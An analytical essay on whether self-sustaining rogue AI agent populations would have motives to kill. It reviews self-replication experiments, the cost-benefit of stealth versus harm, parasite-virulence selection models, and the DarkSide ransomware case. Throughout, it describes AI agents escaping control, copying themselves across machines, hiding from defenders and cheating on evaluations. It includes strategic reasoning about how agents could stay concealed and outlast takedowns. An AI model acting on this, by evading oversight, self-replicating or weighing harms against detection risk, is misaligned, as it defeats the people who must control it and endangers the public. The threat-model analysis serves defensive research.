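# Would self-interested rogue AI populations have a motive to cause mass casualties?

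## What is a rogue AI population, and what would count as a motive to kill?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using a language model to choose each one. A language model is software that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text, and can now also write code and operate a computer. Agents browse the web, run programs, send messages and spend money. Nearly all of them work for somebody who can correct them or turn them off. A rogue AI agent is one that acts over long periods and that no person or organisation can direct or switch off. A rogue population consists of many such agents, often exact or altered copies of one another, that sustain themselves and spread.

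METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described such populations as a distinct threat in 2024. Some people fear that they would cause mass casualties, meaning a thousand or more deaths from one act or one connected campaign. People disagree about whether the agents would have any reason to. Agents that aim to survive might do best to avoid attention, because governments and companies can destroy them and would try much harder after a massacre. But some agents might have hostile goals, perhaps because whoever released them wanted them to. Others might work for paying killers, cause deaths while committing ordinary crimes, threaten to kill people unless they receive a ransom, or retaliate against people trying to delete them.

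### What makes an agent rogue

Although the word "rogue" suggests a mutiny, the definition above depends only on who has control, so an agent can become rogue without rebelling. Its owner may lose interest or disappear while it goes on earning money. Someone may also release it deliberately, a route that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists alongside the agents' own efforts to undermine control. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses the word as an anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues, which is a fair complaint about much of the news coverage.

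*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact account of what such a system would have to be able to do. It must work without live human oversight, get and spend enough resources to keep itself running, move or copy itself so that no single company can easily shut it down, and change its methods when conditions change. An agent can have only some of these abilities. For example, one that earns enough to cover its expenses but runs on a single rented server stops running when the hosting company closes the account, however much money it has. Once an agent can start copies elsewhere, its lineage persists, meaning the agent together with its copies and their altered descendants.

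### Two ways of copying

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and stored in very large files. An agent that copies those files to another machine and starts the model there has made a second agent that doesn't depend on the first.

The other way is to copy only the text that makes one agent different from the next. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by a writer who posts as eggsyntax, describes how this would work with OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents that became popular early in 2026. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold an OpenClaw agent's personality and instructions. The reasoning happens in a company's model, which the agent pays for by use. Suppose a user tells her agent to copy itself. Overnight it uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, moves the files across and starts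 the new copy. By morning she has two agents with the same habits. This example isn't alarming, but the steps would be the same if she had stopped paying attention.

An agent's text is much smaller than a model's weights. eggsyntax allows a generous megabyte for the text, including the agent's history, and a terabyte for the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text takes about one second to send and the weights take more than nine days. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, stored the same way, take about twelve hours.

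Copying text is therefore easy, but the agent still depends on the company that rents out the model, which can notice the agent and refuse to serve it. Copying weights removes this dependence but limits which models are practical. Some of the strongest are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and they have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Developers don't have that control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and some of these models are small enough for modest hardware. A rogue population that lasted would therefore probably run on open-weight models, or on others weaker than the best. A population that rented a leading model could be an exception until the provider noticed. But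 a rogue population would more likely be less capable than the systems available to defenders, meaning the governments, cloud providers, AI companies and security firms able to find and shut down rogue agents.

### What the agents need to keep going

The agents need computing power, money and some concealment. An agent that buys its computing power honestly needs money first. Qu and colleagues write the condition as E[R] ≥ C, meaning that expected revenue over a period must at least cover that period's costs. These costs include the model, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts.

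In April 2026 they found limited evidence that agents could meet this condition for long. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agents had completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. One agent had reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. A cheap model cost about $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 for a full week. These figures come from different systems, so comparing them proves little, but they suggest earnings roughly equal to running costs. They also predate the models of late 2026. Theft, fraud, and running on other people's machines without paying would change this balance.

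Qu and colleagues add a second condition for the lineage as a whole, that new copies must start up faster than defenders remove old ones. Suppose each running copy produces on average one new copy every ten days, and defenders remove 8% of copies a day. The population then grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If defenders remove 12% a day instead, it halves in about the same time, so a small change in how hard people look for the agents can determine whether the population survives.

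Hiding may be easy at first because, as eggsyntax points out, an agent that does no visible harm looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The first difficulty for defenders is therefore noticing it. They can then pressure the hosting company, the model provider or the payment system, or exploit flaws in the agent's software. An agent that rents a commercial model on an ordinary host is easy to stop, but one that runs an open-weight model across scattered machines could be very hard to stop.

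### How far self-replication has come

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international panel of experts, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control permanently, though they were getting better at operating on their own. This was consistent with earlier results from RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Stickland and colleagues built in 2025 to test whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of a model's weights, install them on new computers, and stay there. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of carrying out the whole process.

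Part of that judgement is now out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Air, Volkov and colleagues in May 2026, showed that open-weight models could break into another machine, copy their own weights onto it and start a working replica. The best of these models, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In one trial, a single instruction started a chain across four machines on three continents, with each replica attacking the next machine, and three successive copies were in place after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which had no access to their own weights and so had to install an open-weight model instead. Their success rate rose from 6% for the May 2025 version to 81% for the February 2026 version. The targets were easy, each with one planted weakness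 and no defences.

Then in October, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reported tests at Anthropic on much cheaper hardware. The team got a 26-billion-parameter model to run slowly by splitting it across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. On a simulated network of eight devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but had trouble combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and thought that replicators built on them would spread slowly, doubling over days, with no central point at which to stop them. ABC News's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quoted Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and also to prepare for replicators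 that never go away.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. As Nolan reports, he noted that the company's own test software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The missing password matters a good deal because real networks are harder to break into, although many household devices have very little protection. The instruction to spread matters less for the threat, since anyone who wanted a rogue population could give the same one. But because of that instruction, the tests did not measure whether a model would start copying itself unprompted.

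None of these experiments shows a population supporting itself financially for months while people hunt it. In October, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) that AI agents had already broken into systems and out of containment, but he classed full escape as still hypothetical. The break-ins included real outside systems that Anthropic's models compromised during tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). No self-sustaining rogue population seems to have come to public notice by early December, though a quiet one could exist unnoticed.

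### Why survival serves almost any goal

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its designers had asked for. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general claim now called instrumental convergence, which is that a few instrumental goals, including survival, are useful for so many terminal goals that we can expect very different agents to share them.

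An agent that survives longer can achieve more of whatever it values. If it achieves one unit a week, such as a poem written or a coin stolen, and has a 10% chance of being destroyed each week, it can expect to last ten weeks and achieve ten units. Cutting the weekly risk to 1% raises both figures to a hundred, whatever the units are. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves a related theorem. In a broad class of environments, including ones where shutdown is possible, most goals make it optimal to keep many options open.

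The theorem applies to agents that pursue a goal perfectly, which language models do not. An agent with a short task has little reason to survive after finishing it, and one that cares about its lineage may treat any single copy as disposable. Even so, most agents that last will act as if they want to survive, either because survival serves their goals or because agents that act otherwise have disappeared. Here, "self-interested" means that an agent acts to keep itself or its lineage in existence. Such an agent has a reason to gather money and machines. Whether it also has a reason to kill depends on whether deaths would help it survive.

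### Four things that "motive" can mean

An agent might want deaths for their own sake, as a terminal goal. For example, a doomsday sect could train an agent to regard human extinction as good and then release it. The threat of being destroyed would give this agent a reason to wait for a good moment, but no reason to give up the goal.

An agent might instead want deaths as a means to something else, which would be an instrumental motive. For example, it might kill the staff of a company hunting it so that it can stay online, or poison a town because a client paid it to. It would lose that reason to kill if killing brought a worse response than it averted, or if it found an easier way to the same end.

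Deaths can also be a side effect that the agent accepts. For example, an agent might lock a hospital's computers to extort money, and patients might die because they can't be treated. The attack would have served its purpose equally well if they had lived. The harms that eggsyntax considers most foreseeable from self-copying agents are also by-products of seeking resources, but they are far milder: scams, phishing, spam and wasted computing power. When deaths are a side effect, the important questions are whether the agent foresees them and whether they harm its interests.

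Finally, harmful behaviour can spread because it aids copying, even when there is no motive behind it. A chain letter, for example, gets copied more often if it threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain. Suppose a chance edit to one agent's files leads it to take over every machine within reach, including some that run medical equipment. If that agent leaves more descendants than more cautious copies do, the behaviour becomes common and people may die, though no agent ever considered their deaths. A threat of punishment has no effect on such behaviour unless defenders actually remove the copies that have it faster than the others.

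A court would call only the first two a motive to kill. All four affect whether people die, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. The case for quiet survival, for instance, applies directly to killing as a means but hardly at all to killing as a terminal goal.

### Motive and capability

Having a motive to kill a thousand people is separate from being able to do it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs motivation, capability and weak control all at once. Rogue agents are under weak control by definition, but they can have motivation without capability, or the reverse. In experiments by Air and colleagues, one open-weight model refused the instruction to break in and copy itself in 77 of 124 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. Both models succeeded in some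 of the runs where they agreed to try. A smaller open-weight model never refused in 31 runs but succeeded in only four.

Capability still affects motive in one way. An agent that weighs consequences has less reason to attempt a killing that would probably fail, because a failed attempt can provoke much of the same pursuit as a successful one, with little or none of the gain.

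## Why might agents that want to survive avoid killing people?

Suppose a rogue agent acts only to keep itself and its copies running. The main threat to it is defenders, who can close its accounts, wipe the machines it uses and freeze its money. They can't chase every agent at once, so they go after the ones that do the most damage. If an agent killed a thousand people, governments would hunt it with money, staff and legal powers that they would never use against a spammer. The killing would also bring the agent little that it couldn't get from fraud or honest work, so it is better off avoiding attention.

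This is the argument for stealth, and some parts of it are much firmer than others.

### How defenders choose their targets

The argument works only if defenders are dangerous to rogue agents but overstretched. If defenders could remove every rogue agent, an agent would gain nothing by keeping quiet. The history of malicious software suggests that defenders can do great damage without eliminating their target. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021 to shut down the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

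In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional forecast, governments can't get rid of all rogue agents without closing most data centres, which would cost too much. They and the leading AI companies therefore target the most harmful agents first. By November 2026 in the story, there are about 100,000 rogue agents, of which about 70% pursue money and only 3% pursue destruction. The destructive share stays small because defenders concentrate on it, but it never reaches zero because some other agents keep turning destructive. The numbers are invented, but the defenders' priorities seem realistic.

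Nobody knows how much a massacre would intensify the hunt for rogue AIs, but a population could be very sensitive to the increase. In the earlier example of a population that doubles in about five weeks, a massacre that raised the removal rate by half would make the population shrink.

The same writer's *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* applies this reasoning to a far more capable AI. The writer expects to have it lie low after escaping, to avoid provoking extreme measures such as a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. But the post also describes another author's story, in which an AI escapes unnoticed, prepares in secret, and then releases engineered diseases in 30 cities. An agent can hide because it plans to kill later, so the argument for stealth holds only while the agent has reason to fear defenders.

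### When would a harmful act pay?

A simple inequality captures the agent's choice. A harmful act pays only if

G > Δp × V

where G is what the agent gains from the act, Δp is the added chance that defenders destroy it as a result, and V is the value to the agent of continuing to operate. The right-hand side is the provocation cost, meaning the loss the agent should expect from the defenders' response.

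Suppose an agent values its future at $1 million and could gain $50,000 from an act that raises its chance of destruction by 50 percentage points. The expected loss is 0.5 × $1 million, or $500,000, which is ten times the gain. The act would be worthwhile only if it added less than 5 percentage points of risk.

V depends on how long the agent expects to last. An agent that makes $10,000 a week in profit and faces a 1% weekly risk of destruction can expect to run for 100 weeks, which gives the $1 million in the example. If the weekly risk is already 10%, it can expect only ten weeks and $100,000, so the same $50,000 act is worthwhile as long as the added risk of destruction is below 50%. An agent that expects defenders to destroy it whatever it does has nothing to lose, so the test gives it no reason for restraint.

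The formula counts the gain in full even if the agent doesn't survive, which makes sense if the money goes to its copies. If the gain is worthless to a destroyed agent, the act has to earn more to be worth the risk. An act that halves the agent's chance of survival would have to double the value of surviving, which in the example means earning $1 million.

An agent that needs money can also get it without killing, which may be the strongest reason to expect it to avoid killing. Suppose it could spend the same weeks on a fraud that earns $45,000 and adds 1% to its risk. The lethal act would earn only $5,000 more, which would justify at most half a percentage point of extra risk. To be worth choosing, a killing would have to be either much more profitable than ordinary crime or almost as safe. Paid murder and extortion are the obvious candidates for large profits.

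The dollar figures are only illustrations, and an agent might value things that have no price. An agent that wanted deaths for their own sake would count them as part of G, and the test could then favour mass killing.

### Agents that need people alive

Rogue agents also depend on people, who run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres. People are the agents' customers and fraud victims too.

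In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a milestone called self-sufficient AI, which a set of AI systems would reach once it had enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that killed everyone before then would also destroy themselves.

Present AI systems are far from self-sufficient. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs. Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than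 a 10% chance within twenty. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra expects better AI to make them useful soon, while Lee doubts that they will quickly match human hands or become cheap to repair.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer thinks an AI could cause human extinction only if it wanted to, controlled the means to do it, persuaded people to help while it stayed hidden, and could keep operating after society collapsed.

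These are good reasons for a survival-minded agent not to kill everyone, but much weaker reasons not to kill a thousand people. A thousand deaths would remove one person in eight million, so the power would stay on and the agent would still have plenty of customers. The agent has more reason to hold back if the attack would damage something it uses. A long regional blackout would stop any copies running in that region, and an epidemic that kept technicians at home could eventually stop copies across a larger area. But an agent that looks only a few months ahead might not care about chip factories, since the machines it already uses will last for years.

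AIs' dependence on people could also fade before they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra points out that once AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. The weaker agents likely to make up an early rogue population are far from that point, and fear of defenders discourages them from an attack that kills thousands far more than dependence does.

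### DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline

No rogue AI population is known to exist, so the closest evidence comes from criminals who want money and fear attention. DarkSide was a ransomware gang. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. DarkSide's developers leased their software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and gave the developers a share of the ransoms. The scheme had been running since September 2020, according to *BlackMatter Ransomware*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners.

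Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee of the Colonial Pipeline Company found a ransom note on its office network. The company's pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Staff didn't know how far the intruders had got, so they began shutting the pipeline down to protect its control systems. By 6:10 a.m. all 5,500 miles had stopped. The company's chief executive gave this account to Congress a month later (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). The pipeline began to restart on the evening of 12 May, after days of panic buying and fuel shortages. By then Colonial had paid a ransom of about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million.

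Almost at once, on 8 May, a group of private companies, with help from US agencies, disrupted the continuing attacks on Colonial and more than two dozen other victims (Robertson and Turton, 2021). Two days later DarkSide posted a statement: "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society" (quoted in Fortune, 2021). The gang promised to check each company that its partners wanted to attack, "to avoid social consequences in the future".

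On 13 May President Biden said that the United States would try to disrupt the gang's ability to operate. At about the same time, DarkSide told its affiliates that it had lost its servers and that someone had emptied its payment account. It closed the scheme "due to pressure from the US", according to The Hill's *US denies disrupting Russian cyber group behind Colonial pipeline hack*, and promised decryption tools for victims who hadn't paid.

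Other criminals were also alarmed. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site about computer crime, reported that another ransomware gang, REvil, had forbidden its affiliates to attack hospitals, schools or governments and now required approval for each target. XSS, a Russian crime forum, banned discussion of ransomware schemes, and its administrator complained of "too much publicity".

Authorities kept pursuing DarkSide after it closed. On 7 June the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins Colonial had paid. In November the US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to DarkSide's leaders, according to DW's *US issues $10m bounty in hunt for DarkSide hackers* (2021). The following January Russia arrested several ransomware suspects, and a US official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity*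 (2022) that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack.

The case is good evidence that defenders respond to harm. DarkSide had been extorting companies for about eight months before it stopped the pipeline. Brenntag, a chemical distributor, had also paid it 78 bitcoins, slightly more than Colonial did, but it was the attack that left drivers without fuel that drew in the president. In *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*, Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, said that when ransomware attacks hit critical infrastructure, "we will spare no effort in our response".

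The attack also looks like a bad deal for DarkSide's developers. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the affiliate behind the attack took 85% of the ransom and DarkSide took 15%, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). DarkSide's share would have been about $660,000. Elliptic put the amount drained from the gang's wallet at $5 million, according to iTnews' *DarkSide ransomware crims quit as Colonial Pipeline attack backfires*. On these figures, the developers lost more than seven times what they earned from the attack, and they also lost their business.

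That is true only if someone else really took the gang's money. *US government denies disrupting Russian ransomware ring that hacked Colonial Pipeline* (Nakashima, 2021) reported that four US officials denied their government had disrupted the gang, that experts suspected a ploy, and that some affiliates complained the ringleaders hadn't paid them. If the leaders emptied the account themselves, the uproar helped them hide that they were robbing their partners.

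In either case the retreat may have been brief. The security firm Intel 471, quoted in Krebs on Security, expected many of the operators to return under new names. In July 2021 a gang called BlackMatter appeared, which CISA described as a possible rebrand of DarkSide. It attacked numerous American organisations, then announced in November that it was closing, again because of pressure from the authorities (The Record, *BlackMatter ransomware says its shutting down due to pressure from local authorities*, 2021). BlackMatter claimed it didn't attack health care, but the US health department, HHS, noted that the gang's suspected predecessors had listed health-sector victims.

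So the criminals do seem to have feared attention, and some changed their rules because of it, but only after the damage was done. DarkSide began checking targets three days after the attack, and the shortage followed from Colonial's decision to stop the pipeline, which the attackers may not have expected. The case also involved fuel shortages rather than mass death. A massacre would surely have brought a harsher response, but that prospect would deter an agent only if it considered the response beforehand.

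### What the argument takes for granted

The stealth argument depends on four assumptions: agents can foresee how others will respond to their actions, defenders can trace the harm to the agents, the agents value their own future, and they would suffer the consequences themselves.

It seems fairly safe to assume that investigators could trace agents that handle money. They followed Colonial's ransom through Bitcoin's public ledger to an address whose key the FBI held, and an agent that used Bitcoin would leave the same kind of trail. The assumption is less safe for an agent that can change its name and accounts, or whose crimes look like a human gang's. Rogue agents may also become harder to remove even when defenders find them, which would lower Δp. Vermes reports in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* that, after a 2026 study of whether agents could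 run without permission inside AI companies, METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

After a massacre, defenders might tighten identity checks on everyone who rents computing power, or shut down whole services, before they had identified the culprit. The guilty agent would then share the effects of these restrictions with many others, and an agent that expected the others to bear most of them would have less reason to hold back. Something like this happened to DarkSide's affiliates, who lost their access to the scheme whether or not they had taken part in the Colonial Pipeline attack.

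Agents may also care little about the future. A language-model agent focused on one task may disregard what happens to it afterwards, and selection for survival would take time to change that.

Foresight is probably the weakest assumption for current models, which often misjudge consequences. In the same study, METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in "flagrant and elaborate ways", according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. 80,000 Hours blames training that rewards models for being very aggressive about appearing to solve a problem. Cheating in a test doesn't prove poor foresight, since the agent may have nothing to lose if it is caught. But a habit formed where getting caught has no consequences could persist where getting caught leads to a worldwide hunt. Such an agent might take over a hospital's computers to finish a job without considering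 who would come looking for it.

Better models will presumably judge consequences better, but the argument describes what a sensible agent would do, and a large population may include some that aren't sensible. If 99.99% of 100,000 agents correctly predicted how defenders would respond to mass killing, ten would still get it wrong. Most of those ten would probably lack the means to kill a thousand people, but if one had the means, the defenders' response would come too late to deter it.

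## Would competition among the agents reward restraint or harm?

A population of agents can become more cautious even if no agent thinks ahead, as long as defenders keep removing reckless agents while cautious ones keep copying themselves. It can also become more dangerous if recklessness speeds up copying by more than it increases losses to defenders.

### How selection works on agents

Biologists call this process natural selection. In Richard Lewontin's formulation, it requires only three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring inherit the differences. As Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, none of this depends on DNA. It also doesn't require any individual to want anything.

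A rogue population could meet all three conditions. An agent might edit the text files that hold its personality, and its copies would inherit the edit. Suppose 1% of agents carry an edit that lets their numbers grow by 5% a day, while the rest grow by 2%. After a little over five months, the carriers would make up half the population.

Natural selection requires variation as well as copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, which makes them a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. An agent that copied its weights and instructions unchanged would be much the same, but many agents rewrite their own notes and instructions as they work.

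Selection doesn't always favour harm. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites Tierra and Avida, two research systems in which self-copying programs competed for scarce computing resources. The programs evolved cooperation as well as parasitism.

### The trade-off that parasites face

Biologists have long asked why some parasites kill their hosts while others do little damage. Experiments never confirmed a universal trend toward milder parasites, according to *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses*. An early theory had predicted one because a dead host can't spread its parasites.

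The idea that replaced it is a trade-off. A parasite that takes more from its host can multiply and spread faster, but it may also kill the host sooner and so have less time to spread. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, express this with a standard formula for the number of new infections that one infected host causes:

R₀ = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here β is the rate of transmission and S is the density of hosts that the parasite could still infect. The denominator is the total rate at which infections end because the host dies of something else (μ), the parasite kills it (ν), or it recovers (γ). If taking more from the host raises both β and ν, the most successful parasite may be one that does moderate damage.

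A similar calculation works for rogue agents. Let v be the harm an agent does while gathering resources, on an arbitrary scale. Suppose it makes √v copies a week, so that doing four times the harm only doubles its rate of copying. Suppose also that it faces a weekly removal rate of d + cv. The first part, d, covers removals that have nothing to do with how harmful the agent is, such as a hosting company closing old accounts. The second part grows with harm, and c measures how strongly harm attracts defenders. The agent lasts 1/(d + cv) weeks on average, so over its lifetime it makes

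√v / (d + cv)

copies. This is largest when d + cv = 2cv, which means that the most successful level of harm is v = d/c.

With d = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the best level is 0.5. Doubling d to 0.2 doubles the best level to 1.0. The table shows the number of lifetime copies at three levels of harm.

| Removal rates | v = 0.25 | v = 0.5 | v = 1.0 | Most successful v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1, c = 0.2 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 3.33 | 0.5 |
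| d = 0.2, c = 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| d = 0.1, c = 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Removal that ignores how harmful an agent is therefore favours more harmful agents, because an agent that will probably disappear soon anyway gives up less by attracting attention. Doubling c instead of d cuts the best achievable number of copies by the same amount, to 2.5, but halves the most successful level of harm. This is the basic argument for takedowns that spare less harmful agents.

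### How far to trust the model

This is only an illustration, because I chose functions that are easy to work with and nobody has measured the real ones.

Whether competition rewards restraint or harm depends mostly on how the agents' copying rate changes as they do more harm. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that moderate harm is a parasite's best strategy only if each extra unit of harm adds less spread than the last. If each unit adds more, the most harmful parasite does best. The most harmful rogue agents would also do best if, for example, seizing twice as many machines let them copy themselves more than twice as fast.

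The model also assumes a population that has stopped growing. While a population is still expanding into unused machines, how fast an agent multiplies matters more than how many copies it makes over its lifetime, so the agents with the largest √v − d − cv spread fastest. With c = 0.2, that expression is largest at v = 6.25, more than twelve times the level that does best in a settled population. Cressler and colleagues report the same pattern for parasites. In one experiment with a virus that infects bacteria, the more damaging of two strains dominated early in the epidemic, and the milder one won once most of the bacteria carried the virus. A young rogue population might therefore be more reckless than an old one.

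Experiments on the effect of indiscriminate killing have given mixed results. Nidelet, Koella and Kaltz (2009), in *Effects of shortened host life span*, killed single-celled hosts early or late to see how their bacterial parasites would evolve. Cressler and colleagues count this among three experiments in which earlier host deaths produced more damaging parasites, as the theory predicts, but they also describe one in which replacing 80% of the hosts had the opposite effect. Silva and Koella (2025), in *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite*, bred a mosquito parasite for six host generations and found that the parasites with more time inside each host became the deadlier ones, which also contradicts the simple theory. If biologists can't reliably predict the result for a mosquito parasite, the model is a weak guide to how harmful rogue agents would become, though it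 does give a reason to worry about removing them at random.

### What is the host?

A rogue agent's host is less obvious than a parasite's, because the agent could depend on computing power, accounts or people. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas considers a case in which people are the hosts. Some chatbot users had encountered "spiral personas", characters that encouraged them to post text that could bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern that produces it harms people. Likewise, a rogue agent's honest account of its intentions may reveal little about what its lineage will do.

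Douglas expects a pattern's harm to depend on how it spreads. A persona that relies on a long private relationship needs its user to stay reasonably well. One that spreads through public posts needs the user to function only long enough to post, and one that spreads by getting its text into the training data of future models doesn't need the user after the upload. If patterns pass directly from one AI to another, selection no longer discourages harm to people. Douglas is unsure whether such patterns would become harmful to humans, but notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals.

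Most rogue agents would probably be closer to that last case, because they would run on computers. An agent that used all of a stolen machine's processing power would slow it down and prompt the owner to investigate, so selection would favour agents that took less. An agent with access to a bank account might keep that access for months if it took small sums instead of emptying the account. Agents that sold services would need living customers. These pressures protect only what the agent uses. If an agent's crime killed a thousand people who were neither its customers nor its fraud victims, the agent would lose no host, and only the defenders' response would select against such agents.

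But killing strangers wouldn't usually help an agent make copies either. Selection would favour killing only if it came with a trait that did help, such as a readiness to seize any machine regardless of what it was doing.

Douglas also lists ways the comparison with parasites fails. Patterns of text can mix freely, so strains may not stay distinct. The models they run on change or disappear within months. People control training and can redesign the platforms. AI systems, unlike parasites, can also reason.

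The agents' ability to reason probably matters most here. A lineage that can work out why its copies keep disappearing could change its behaviour at once, without waiting for selection to remove the careless ones. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that evolution among AIs that design their successors will differ radically from biological evolution. Reasoning would also help agents discover profitable crimes and copy them from one another.

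### When other agents pay for an attack

The previous section's test, G > Δp × V, includes only the attacker's own losses. Suppose there are 10,000 lineages, and one of them earns $50,000 from an attack. Defenders respond by tightening checks on everyone who rents computing power, which costs every lineage $10,000, including the attacker. For a lineage worth $1 million, this is equivalent to one extra percentage point of risk. Together the lineages lose $100 million, 2,000 times what the attack earned, but the attacker still profits by $40,000.

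If a hundred lineages attacked and each attack added a 1% risk, each lineage would have about a 37% chance of surviving. They would all be better off if none attacked, but each would do even better by attacking while the others held back.

Selection can reward an attack even when the attacker loses money, because it depends on how well a lineage does compared with the others. If an attacker gained $50,000 but the crackdown cost every lineage $60,000, the attacker would lose $10,000 overall and the rest would lose $60,000 each. A far-sighted agent would refuse to attack, but lineages that attacked anyway could become a larger share of a shrinking population.

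Something similar happens among parasites when one strain provokes an immune response that also harms others. Cressler and colleagues describe an extreme case in which adult parasitic worms trigger a response that doesn't affect the adults but stops young worms from establishing themselves. Established rogue agents might likewise gain from a crackdown that mainly blocked newcomers.

### Could the agents restrain one another?

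The other lineages would have a reason to stop an attacker. Similarly, after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the criminal forum XSS banned discussion of ransomware schemes. But policing has the same problem as restraint. If stopping the attack costs $20,000, a lineage that does it alone spends $20,000 to avoid a $10,000 loss, while the others benefit for free. If all 10,000 lineages split the cost, each would pay $2, but they would need to find the attacker in advance and make everyone pay. Agents that hide from defenders may be just as hard for other agents to find.

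An easier option would be to tip off the defenders and leave enforcement to them. This seems the most plausible form of policing among rogue agents, although an informant would risk exposing itself.

Nearly identical agents might find it easier to hold back. Many people could release agents built on the same open-weight model with almost the same instructions, and each agent might care about the others as it does about its own copies. In the example, the attack stops being worthwhile once the attacker cares equally about more than five lineages, including its own, because their combined losses then exceed $50,000.

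Selection can produce restraint even in agents that don't care about others. Cressler and colleagues explain that theory predicts closely related pathogen strains sharing a host will exploit it less, because a strain that takes less leaves more for its relatives. Unrelated strains don't gain this benefit from restraint, and in mice carrying several strains of malaria, the most damaging strain came to dominate. Unrelated agents competing for the same machines or fraud victims might similarly take as much as they could before a rival did.

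Near-identical agents also have a reason to hold back that parasites lack. If a hundred of them face the same choice, they will probably all choose the same way. An agent that understood this would compare a gain of $50,000 with a hundred crackdowns costing $10,000 each, or $1 million in total.

Similarity among the agents would help only to a limited extent. Agents with the same weights can make different choices if they have different instructions or memories. A single edit that removed one agent's restraint would let it profit while similar agents held back, and its copies would inherit the edit. Similarity could also increase the harm, since a misjudgement that led one agent to attack might lead all of its near-copies to attack too.

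### Does selection make AIs selfish?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour selfish AIs, even among those that companies build and sell. Boudry and Friederich, who dispute the argument, summarise it as follows. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or those who can return a favour, and advanced AIs would be unrelated to humans and might have little need of their help. Hendrycks therefore expects competition to produce AIs that protect themselves, gather resources and seek dominance.

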